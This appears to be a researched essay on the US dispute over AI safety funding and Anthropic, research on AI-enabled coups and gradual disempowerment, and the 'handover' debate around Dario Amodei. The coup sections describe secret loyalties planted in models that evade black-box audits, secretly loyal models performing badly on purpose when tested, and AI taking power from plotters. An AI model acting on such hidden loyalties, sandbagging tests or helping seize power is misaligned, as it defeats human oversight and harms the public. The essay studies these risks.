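In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors. The donors included Bankman-Fried, the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

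The sums have since grown quickly. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly fund, is now called Coefficient Giving. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports committing $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders give, counting Coefficient's grants a little more broadly. These are six of the larger ones:

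| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million | More than a dozen donors; it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees |
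| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | Nothing | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

The estimates for all 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion in 2026, though some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's share is more than half, down from roughly 70 per cent in 2025. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who have both invested in Anthropic, together funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round in 2026. Sacks is therefore right that safety groups depend on a few rich people, some of whom have had a financial interest in Anthropic.

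But "propaganda money" is a poor description of the largest grants. Coefficient gave $160 million to a new organisation for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress. It also funds policy work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that people who gain expertise at groups doing this work could later "get hired by the regulators". Berger meant this as a public service, but it is almost exactly what Erickson fears.

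Coefficient has tried to remove the financial conflict. In October 2026 it announced that it and Moskovitz's foundation would, by default, give all their shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. This weakens the suggestion that its policy grants are meant to raise the value of its investments, but it doesn't reduce the concentration of influence.

A larger conflict of interest may be coming from Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders. Before Anthropic went public, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share offerings by the two companies would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Groups that hope for this money might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. That would help the company escape scrutiny, which also worries Hawley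 and Sanders.

### What the accused reply

Both Amodeis deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". These denials reject a label but don't refute the ties that *Time* found. Those ties don't show that the movement controls Anthropic either, since a company can take money from a movement's members and share their concerns without following their orders.

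The politicians who most want to restrain AI companies did not get their reasons from effective altruism. Bannon thinks building AI is blasphemy, and Sanders talks about oligarchs, jobs and machines that escape control. Both men were already attacking Silicon Valley for their own reasons when a safety nonprofit organised the assembly where they spoke, though Sacks could point to the nonprofit's role in reply. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction.

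Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that he tries to propose rules that slow down the largest companies and help smaller ones. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an August 2026 post in which Amodei pointed out that many of the rules he has supported exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain level. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, requires only large developers to publish safety protocols.

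Exemptions address the complaint about start-ups quite well. They help less with a challenger that has just crossed the threshold, which pays the same fixed costs as a company a hundred times its size. They may also fail to protect the many small firms that build on open-weight models, because rules on how a powerful model may be released can affect those firms too.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thinks Sacks presents a false choice. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn concedes that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but argues that the public is better off with food safety laws. The comparison only partly helps Amodei, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

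Sacks has financial interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, many of which could gain from light regulation. That doesn't make his argument wrong, just as Tallinn's shares don't make warnings about AI wrong.

### Opposite villains

Hawley says transhumanists despise the common man, and the memo says effective altruists prefer shrimp to American families. Both describe people who hold strange beliefs, hide their influence and look down on ordinary Americans, and both claim to speak for those Americans. Amodei is a target of both charges. Bannon counts him among his four horsemen for building AI, while Trump's allies attack him for saying it is dangerous.

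Sanders and Bannon both want the government to restrain the companies. Sacks thinks an elite would use a new federal agency to take control, and he wants competition to restrain the companies instead. "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," he wrote in August, and "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." A populist could agree with the second half and still doubt that an unregulated market would spread the power around. Amodei doubts it too, because powerful AI requires expensive computing.

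The two supposed elites also have different kinds of power. A philanthropist who wants to limit AI has to persuade a legislature, an agency or a company, any of which can refuse, as Trump did in September. An AI company can train its next model without persuading the public. Still, Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but wouldn't necessarily win a majority vote. A populist would call that elitism, though a pluralist would see nothing wrong with it.

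### Telling capture from caution

Sacks's dispute with Anthropic is partly about the company's motives and partly about how its preferred rules would affect competition. A sincere company could still propose a rule that shuts out its rivals. The most useful evidence is therefore whether the company asks for rules that would burden it more than its competitors, since a company interested only in profit has little reason to do so.

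One rule in Amodei's own plan would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The company with the strongest model would lose the most, and its rivals could catch up. Another rule would require government approval for each frontier model, which would favour companies with plenty of lawyers and testers. If Anthropic gave up the waiting period in negotiations but fought for the approvals, Sacks would have a good case that it wants regulation for its own advantage.

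It also matters whether a rule requires a company to do anything new. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, but it already published a safety framework, so the law changed little for it. Erickson proposes legal liability as a harder test, because the damages a company owes for harm grow with its products, while the cost of an audit doesn't. Amodei's November outline only preserves the liability that companies already have. Tallinn goes further. His priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, all of which could cost Anthropic money, so they are hard to explain as a way to protect his investment.

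A company's private requests are better evidence of its aims than its essays are. Anthropic opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the bill it drafted confidentially in 2026 would have limited those laws more than Amodei was later willing to defend. This is the best evidence so far for Sacks's suspicion. But Anthropic has also delayed its next model without waiting for a law, which Sacks said any worried company could do.

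The safety advocates who criticised the leaked draft did not act like parts of a single network directed by the company. If such criticism faded as donations from Anthropic's shareholders arrived, that would suggest Sacks was right about the money.

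## What researchers say about seizing power with AI

Hawley, Sanders and Sacks all warn that a small group could use AI to take control, but none explains in much detail how. The fullest explanation is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought researches how advanced AI might change the world. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the work while employed at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, so Sacks could count them as part of his "Doomer Industrial Complex". But they share one of his worries, and advise governments not to put all frontier AI development into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary.

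An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI for work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought's April 2025 report on such coups considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. No such AI existed at the time, but according to the report, many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

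### Why rulers need other people

A dictator needs soldiers to carry out his orders, officials to run his offices, and workers to produce something he can tax. Any of them can refuse or stall. After South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, several military commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post, credits them with probably preventing a greater catastrophe.

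AI could remove this restraint, as Amodei also warns. Suppose a coup needs 50 officers to obey an illegal order, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 45 of the officers, the chance that the remaining five all obey is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The plot is then more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, even though the remaining officers are no more willing to break the law.

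Real officers watch one another instead of deciding independently, and many will go along with a coup that looks certain to win. Suppose each officer has a 99 per cent chance of obeying on half of all days and an 81 per cent chance on the rest, depending on the mood in the army. The average is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all 50 obey on a random day is now about 30 per cent. Replacing 45 of them with machines raises it to about 65 per cent, so the danger roughly doubles instead of rising a hundredfold. The example also assumes that a single refusal would stop the coup. A plot that could survive five refusals would have a 62 per cent chance of success with no machines at all, even if the officers decided independently.

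Copies of one AI model are even less independent than officers, since they will tend to obey or refuse together. The 59 per cent figure therefore holds only if the model is certain to obey. If its developers had trained it to refuse illegal orders, and the training worked, the plot would fail every time. Automation could make a coup much easier or much harder, depending on what developers train the models to do.

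### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors. The simplest is an AI workforce openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A company might train AI engineers to follow every legal instruction and decide against further ethical limits because they would slow the work down. During an international crisis, an army might rush to buy autonomous weapons that must obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. A popular president might insist that government AI put presidential directives ahead of everything else, and the courts might allow it.

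The problem is hard to fix because each of these leaders has some legitimate authority. An army of machines shouldn't ignore its commander-in-chief, but requiring it to obey lawful orders doesn't settle what it should do in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what is lawful.

The next risk factor is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. Officials, employees and foreign spies could try to plant one, but Forethought suspects the leaders of AI companies most, because they control how the systems are made. A chief executive who had replaced the human staff with obedient AI could have it pass a secret loyalty to the next generation of models, which would pass it on in turn. The loyalty might be several generations old by the time an army tested a system it was considering buying.

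Research on secret loyalties is new. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician in small models and found that testing the models from outside mostly missed it, but checking the training data caught it. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates insider attacks on AI systems as moderately likely and warns that executives may face "unprecedented temptation" if AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is more hopeful and thinks defenders have structural advantages, though he says work remains.

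A secret loyalty differs from the power that Carlson complained about. Critics can read and dispute OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, but an AI with a secret loyalty would appear to follow the published rules while working for someone else. The difference isn't always sharp. *AI Integrity* points out that human organisations, such as newspapers with strong-willed owners, already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty.

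The last risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a person, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Because the copies wouldn't need sleep or weekends, they could do as much work as 5 to 50 billion people. Nobody could compete with a group that had the only workforce like this, whereas many groups that each had one could keep one another in check.

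Access could narrow if the number of leading developers shrinks, whether because costs rise, one company uses AI to speed up its research, or a government merges the companies for security. It could also narrow inside a company. Safety rules might keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI can do the research itself, few employees would need access to the newest model, so few would be able to notice how the chief executive was using it.

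Each risk factor makes the others worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could plant loyalties that no one else had the skill to find, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly when outsiders tested it.

### Three routes to power

The most direct route is a military coup. A leader could order openly loyal machines to seize the government, or someone outside the chain of command could take control of the machines by hacking them or through a loyalty secretly built into them. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

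A company leader might instead build a private force. Anyone who tries this today needs thousands of recruits and years of preparation, so the government would find out. A company with a large robot industry and a near monopoly on advanced AI could work faster and with few human witnesses. This scenario best fits the populist fear of AI executives, and it is the only one of Forethought's military scenarios that doesn't require the state's own forces to adopt autonomous weapons first. But the company would need an enormous technical lead and automated factories, and the government would have to fail to inspect them in time.

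The third route, which political scientists call backsliding, is slower. An elected leader dismantles the checks on his own power while elections and courts continue. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could watch far more people and enforce minor laws only against opponents. If AI did this work, there would be no officials to leak or delay an improper order. A leader with better AI than everyone else could also plan campaigns and find legal loopholes that opponents missed.

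The third route is the most plausible because it needs the least new technology. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that modern democracies erode more often through leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarianism and finds that features such as centralised data and weak oversight recur in both democracies and autocracies. These features don't depend on highly accurate or advanced AI.

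The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at 10 per cent. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but none relied on AI, so the estimate is mostly a judgment. Even a much lower figure would be worrying, because Forethought thinks such a coup could be unusually hard to reverse. Ordinary dictators have to keep their allies happy, but a dictator with loyal machines could get rid of those allies, and strikes would achieve little if machines did the work.

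### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve human needs largely because they can't run without people. Payments to workers have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. People therefore influence the economy just by working and shopping.

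If AI does most of the work, this influence fades. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens, and one with automated police has less reason to fear them. Culture changes too, as people get their news, entertainment and even companionship from AI. Each change makes the others harder to resist. A company that profits from replacing workers, for instance, can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let it replace more.

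In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems use these resources more profitably. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough.

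This future differs somewhat from the one Bannon fears. A chief executive who leaves more decisions to AI each year, because competitors do the same, also gives up power. The owners might stay rich for a while, but eventually the system might not serve them either.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more emphasis on the people and organisations at the top. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power. They draw on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because the government doesn't need them as taxpayers. They argue that if intelligence comes from data centres, governments and companies everywhere could have the same incentive to neglect people.

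Their evidence is more mixed than the word "curse" suggests. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Autocrats ruled both countries for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, a democracy, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil.

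Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they believe their survival depends on it. This connects the intelligence curse with the research on coups, because a ruler would have less reason to copy Oman if loyal machines protected him from his people. Norway gives more hope. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research showing that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil escaped the political damage it did elsewhere.

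Drago and Laine also argue that if governments come to depend on AI companies for revenue as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that is a sign the curse is taking hold. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's government revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's in 2022. This share is a poor warning sign by itself, because Norway's government still looks after its people very well.

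They propose a three-part remedy. Governments and engineers should protect the world against AI disasters, partly so that nobody can use the danger as an excuse to centralise control. Companies should build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and eventually AI that answers to individual users. Democracies should also bring their institutions closer to ordinary citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, adds that governments should pass it early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. It makes the same comparison with oil states, but wrongly claims that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, and so overlooks the best evidence that rulers can choose to share wealth.

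Hadshar has since described a future between a coup and a gradual decline. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her view, an elite could have AI so capable that laws, elections and strikes survived on paper but no longer had much effect. This is as close as any of these researchers come to Hawley's picture of technocratic oligarchy. It also challenges Altman's hope that wide use of AI will spread power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes the case of a developer who makes AI available to everyone but keeps almost all the economic gains.

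### Reasons for doubt

Someone who tried to seize power with AI might lose it to the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a ruler can't win its loyalty or threaten it with prison. The ruler would also face growing numbers of unemployed citizens with many grievances. OpenAI's trouble with its own agents in July 2026 suggests that anyone seeking power this way should take the risk of losing control of the AI seriously.

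Forethought replies that a coup needs only an AI that appears obedient. Plotters who noticed that their AI was misaligned would probably not use it. Plotters who didn't notice might hold power until the AI took it from them, which would leave everyone else no better off. If researchers learn to make AI reliably obedient, they will remove one of the plotters' best reasons to hold back. *Extreme power concentration* makes this point about AI safety work in general, because AI that does exactly what its operators want gives them immense power.

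Another objection is that nobody will have exclusive access for long. The leading American companies are close together, and several roughly equal rivals could expose or resist one another's plots. Forethought accepts that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous than several similar ones, but adds that a lead of a few months could become very large if AI starts to improve itself quickly. A president with a loyal automated army wouldn't need better AI than everyone else, because the army's weapons and obedience would be enough. Giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities would help terrorists, so Forethought wants several trusted groups to share them, including auditors, legislators from different parties and some of the company's own employees.

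Institutions may also adapt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI, answers the fear of disempowerment by saying people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting will be enough. Politicians might come to rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and automated agencies might become too complicated for elected officials to supervise. Elections would then replace politicians without changing much else. That is possible, but voters and legislators would have to fail to respond for many years, and people who are losing their jobs have strong reasons to respond.

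*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts disaster has to explain how it becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. The account of military coups does this fairly well, because machines replace the soldiers who would have refused, but the slower scenarios do it less well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might instead lead to strikes, bans or a collapse in investment long before AI had replaced everyone.

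Gradual disempowerment is also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts the danger but says the idea still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Until researchers can say how much lost influence is too much, people could disagree about whether a rise in government use of AI is an early stage of disempowerment or an improvement in public service.

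### Which safeguards exist

Forethought proposes rules against using AI to seize power, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to keep any one person from controlling too much. It says it advises staff at frontier AI companies, so some of the people it wants to restrain may have heard its advice directly. The table compares its main proposals and some from the 2026 post with what companies and the US government have done.

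| Proposal | What exists |
|---|---|
| Models refuse to help anyone seize power | Anthropic's constitution for Claude has such a rule |
| Companies publish the rules their models should follow | OpenAI and Anthropic do |
| Outsiders inspect models, with access to training data and code | Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators |
| Binding limits on autonomous weapons | A Defense Department directive, which the department can withdraw |
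| Rules for general-purpose AI in the military | None specific to it |
| Government AI doesn't serve a party | An executive order requires it to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but Congress hasn't made this law |
| Government AI puts the law above its instructions | Still a proposal |
| Government keeps full records of its AI use for Congress to check | Not in place |

AI companies have done more than the government to guard against the use of AI to seize power, although the government controls the army. Forethought reports that American forces are said to have used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in the conflict with Iran. The company that supplies a model often can't check how the government uses it, because many contracts forbid the company to keep any data. Much of the work is also secret, and Congress often lacks the access or expertise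 to examine it. Forethought suggests adding safeguards to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway. It prefers rules that don't slow the military's use of AI much, because a democracy also has to survive its foreign rivals.

Anthropic's rule comes closest to restoring the protection of an officer who refuses orders. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, the constitution tells Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that the document guards against concentrated power in many other places. If this rule worked perfectly in the invented example, the 45 machines would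 protect people better than the 45 officers they replaced.

But Anthropic trains the model it might ask for help, so its leaders could change the rule or train a different model without it. Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because a real one protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. The rule on illegitimate power is a partial exception, since it requires Claude to disobey Anthropic if the company seeks such power, but no outside body can enforce it.

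The word "illegitimate" also leaves a lot to interpretation. Forethought considers who should decide unclear cases and finds a danger in every answer. If the AI follows what the people who wrote the rules meant, they gain power that nobody else can see. If it follows a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading, a clever lawyer might persuade it that a loophole is reasonable. Forethought advises testing models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone has to rely on them.

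According to the paper, a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but there are two reasons to adopt them anyway. First, some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so removing the opportunity would stop them. Second, nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to agree now that no one should be allowed to. The second reason is weaker for the head of a leading AI company, who can already make a good guess about who that will be, than for rivals who expect to lose.

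### How the researchers differ from the populists

The researchers care much less than the populists about whether a leader is elected. Forethought sees heads of state and military officers as potential threats, as well as executives. An election can make an official more dangerous, because a president, unlike a chief executive, has a lawful claim to command the army and can ask for obedient machines without arousing much suspicion. According to the 2026 post, AI could free company bosses from human restraints too, but government is a special problem because of its size and its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

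Populists and researchers mostly agree that AI leaders can be stopped. Hawley and Sanders say the law can still restrain them, and Forethought thinks good safeguards could make the risk of someone using AI to seize power very low if work on them starts now. The researchers add that the restraints might fail if AI takes over the work of people who can now refuse to do it.

Forethought's military scenarios depend heavily on the godlike AI that populists describe, because they require systems that outperform the best human experts. Slower scenarios are less dependent on it, since a government can misuse ordinary AI to watch its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through many small improvements in AI rather than a sudden leap.

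The populists and the researchers differ most on the claim that AI leaders will rule ordinary people. Hawley and Bannon base it on the leaders' motives, citing transhumanism, the pursuit of eternal life and contempt for the common man. The researchers focus on the opportunity to take power, so personal details such as whether Altman sleeps badly or Amodei gives his money away matter little to their argument. A well-meaning leader could be replaced by a worse one, or could come to believe during a crisis that taking control was responsible.

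This is a stronger argument than the populists' because it doesn't depend on knowing what the executives want. But opportunity alone doesn't show that a coup is likely. American generals have had the weapons to attempt one for generations and haven't tried. Forethought would answer, correctly, that the generals needed their soldiers' help, but many generals presumably didn't want to rule either. Any estimate of the danger has to include some guess about what people want.

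The researchers' argument also counts against remedies like Bannon's call to nationalise SpaceX. If the government nationalised the leading AI companies, the president would control both the most capable AI and the army. Forethought warns against almost exactly this arrangement, whoever is president.

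## Do AI leaders seek godlike power? Their words and documents

The populist charge, unlike the research on coups, depends heavily on whether AI leaders want godlike power. Several leaders say openly that they are building superintelligence, but it is harder to establish what they want to happen afterwards.

A leader might predict that machines will hold power, want them to hold it, want power for himself, or fear that a rival will get it. These positions can sound alike in a short quotation, even though a leader who expects machines to rule over him isn't planning to rule anyone himself.

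### The handover dispute

Handover is a deliberate transfer of decision-making authority from people to AI systems. People in the industry had discussed it for years before it became a public quarrel in November 2026. On the 11th, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described how casually people in San Francisco talked about it. Parekh notes that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a much larger audience on the 16th. On the 25th, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as people can do it safely.

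Supporters of this view reason from the example of self-driving cars. If these cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all. By the same logic, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

The comparison works only for decisions where people agree on what counts as success. We can count crashes because everyone agrees that they are bad, but we can't count a government's failures in the same way because voters disagree about what it should achieve.

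"Free will" is also a confusing name for what is at stake, because people under a dictatorship still have free will but no say in how their country is run. "Self-government" is the better term, and an employee could want AI to make medical decisions without wanting to give up self-government. Mowshowitz (2026) calls the Axios framing uncharitable in *Being Against Handoverism*, since AI already makes some decisions whenever it writes code for him.

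Mills doesn't name the people who described the consensus or say how many employees share it. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees (d'Ancona 2026, *Inside the cult of Anthropic*), so "some" could mean a few dozen researchers or half the company. Anonymous sources are sometimes the only way to learn what a company's staff think, but readers can't tell whether these had a grudge or worked for a competitor. Mowshowitz suspects that the "top AI executives" pushing back against Anthropic in the story were mostly OpenAI's. He also notes that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has publicly disavowed handover.

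Still, Anthropic's competitors didn't invent the view. A man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories told Teslo that he saw no option after superintelligence other than an AI ruling humanity. He added that this was "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everyone dying. He sounded resigned to the outcome he was predicting.

Others do want a handover of power to AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the industry, has described five versions, from an AI that acts as a night watchman to one that acts as God. Teslo reads him as preferring the last. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned with human values, Alexander would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

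The second question is close to the one populists ask. Alexander doesn't run a company, but somebody would have to decide that the AI was good enough to rule, and the people who built it would be best placed to do that. They would have used an enormous amount of power before handing it over to the AI.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay appeared, so the estimate is probably an impression rather than a measurement.

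### "Utopia ruled by god in a box"

Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide that came out during a lawsuit. It described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". This internal description fits the populist charge very closely.

The context of the phrase is much less clear. Mills describes it as a product vision slide from several years ago, and names neither its author nor the lawsuit. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, dates it to 2023. Mowshowitz mentions a slide, probably the same one, from a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. He doubts that it went through full corporate approval and doesn't treat it as a statement by Amodei. A product vision and a safety policy are different subjects, so even the purpose of the presentation is in doubt.

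The slide's wording is ambiguous. In AI safety, a "box" is a way to confine a system, for example by cutting it off from the internet and only letting it answer questions. If the god gives the orders despite being confined, the slide describes handover. If the people confining it decide what to ask and which answers to use, they rule, which is much closer to what Bannon fears. The author may also have been joking, or summarising a view to criticise it.

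The slide shows that someone at Anthropic thought the phrase was worth presenting to colleagues in about 2023. If the company had found the idea unthinkable, the slide probably wouldn't exist. But one line by an unknown author can't establish what the chief executive wanted then, let alone what the company plans now.

### What Amodei had said before

Amodei's own remarks are better evidence, because he made them in public under his own name. Mills collected several.

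The oldest comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he considers how people might live once AI does all the work. One possibility is an economy of AI systems that give resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment ultimately derived from human values. Zhou read this as a future of "loving, paternalistic intelligences" that do everything essential. But Amodei offered it as one of several ideas, including a universal basic income, and warned that all of them had many possible problems. He was speculating, but notably he counted such an economy among the good outcomes.

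In November 2024 Amodei predicted on a podcast that AI systems would become the "PIs", the principal investigators who run scientific laboratories. "They'll be ordering humans or other AI systems around," he said. Amodei was describing who would direct research, but Mills lists the remark under education, which makes it sound as if machines would take charge of students. Some later reports left out the laboratory context, which makes the remark sound like a forecast about society as a whole.

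He was more direct in a *New York Times* interview in February 2026. Where lives or safety are at stake, he said, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though society would need time to adapt. He was stating a preference rather than a prediction, but only for certain cases. Mills reports that Amodei has said there are many others where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which is inconsistent with wanting machines to rule because they are cleverer.

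The same month, he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might one day be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. Such weapons could choose and kill targets without a person's approval. He was willing to consider giving up that decision, which many people would give up last, because he feared a rival.

Amodei was then refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in weapons of this kind. According to d'Ancona, the Defense Department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Amodei ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, even though he risked losing a $200 million contract. The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who later attacked effective altruism, wrote that Amodei "has a God-complex".

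Michael's insult is weak evidence about Amodei's character, since Michael was on the other side of the dispute. Amodei was keeping powerful tools from a government that might abuse them, at considerable cost to his company. But he was also a private citizen telling an elected government's army what it could do with a product, and a populist could reasonably ask who gave him that right. Still, he could only refuse a sale, which is not much like godlike power. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else, and OpenAI took the business.

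### Governing society and doing a task

Amodei answered Axios within hours in a long post on X, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared handing control to AI to the old case for autocracy. A dictator may decide faster than a parliament, but that doesn't justify giving up the parliament. Axios stood by its story.

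Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI finishing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling the first "a terrible idea". His examples of the second were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He thought more automation was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs.

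The distinction between doing a task and governing is sound at the extremes, such as driving a lorry and setting the speed limit, but it is less clear in between. Suppose a welfare office gives an AI every claim for disability benefit, and the law says only that a claimant must be unable to do "suitable work". Deciding each claim is a task, but after a million claims the AI's interpretation of "suitable work" has become the country's policy, though no legislator voted for it. People could keep every formal power of government and still lose much of their control this way, as Kulveit and colleagues also warn. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar warning that in 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand the systems that run finance and politics.

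Amodei's earlier remarks fall on different sides of his line. Running a laboratory is mostly a task, but what an economy should reward people for is a deeply political question, so the 2024 passage is the hardest to reconcile with his denial. He could say that voters would choose such a system and be able to end it. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, notes that he didn't address his previous remarks. He instead cited other essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

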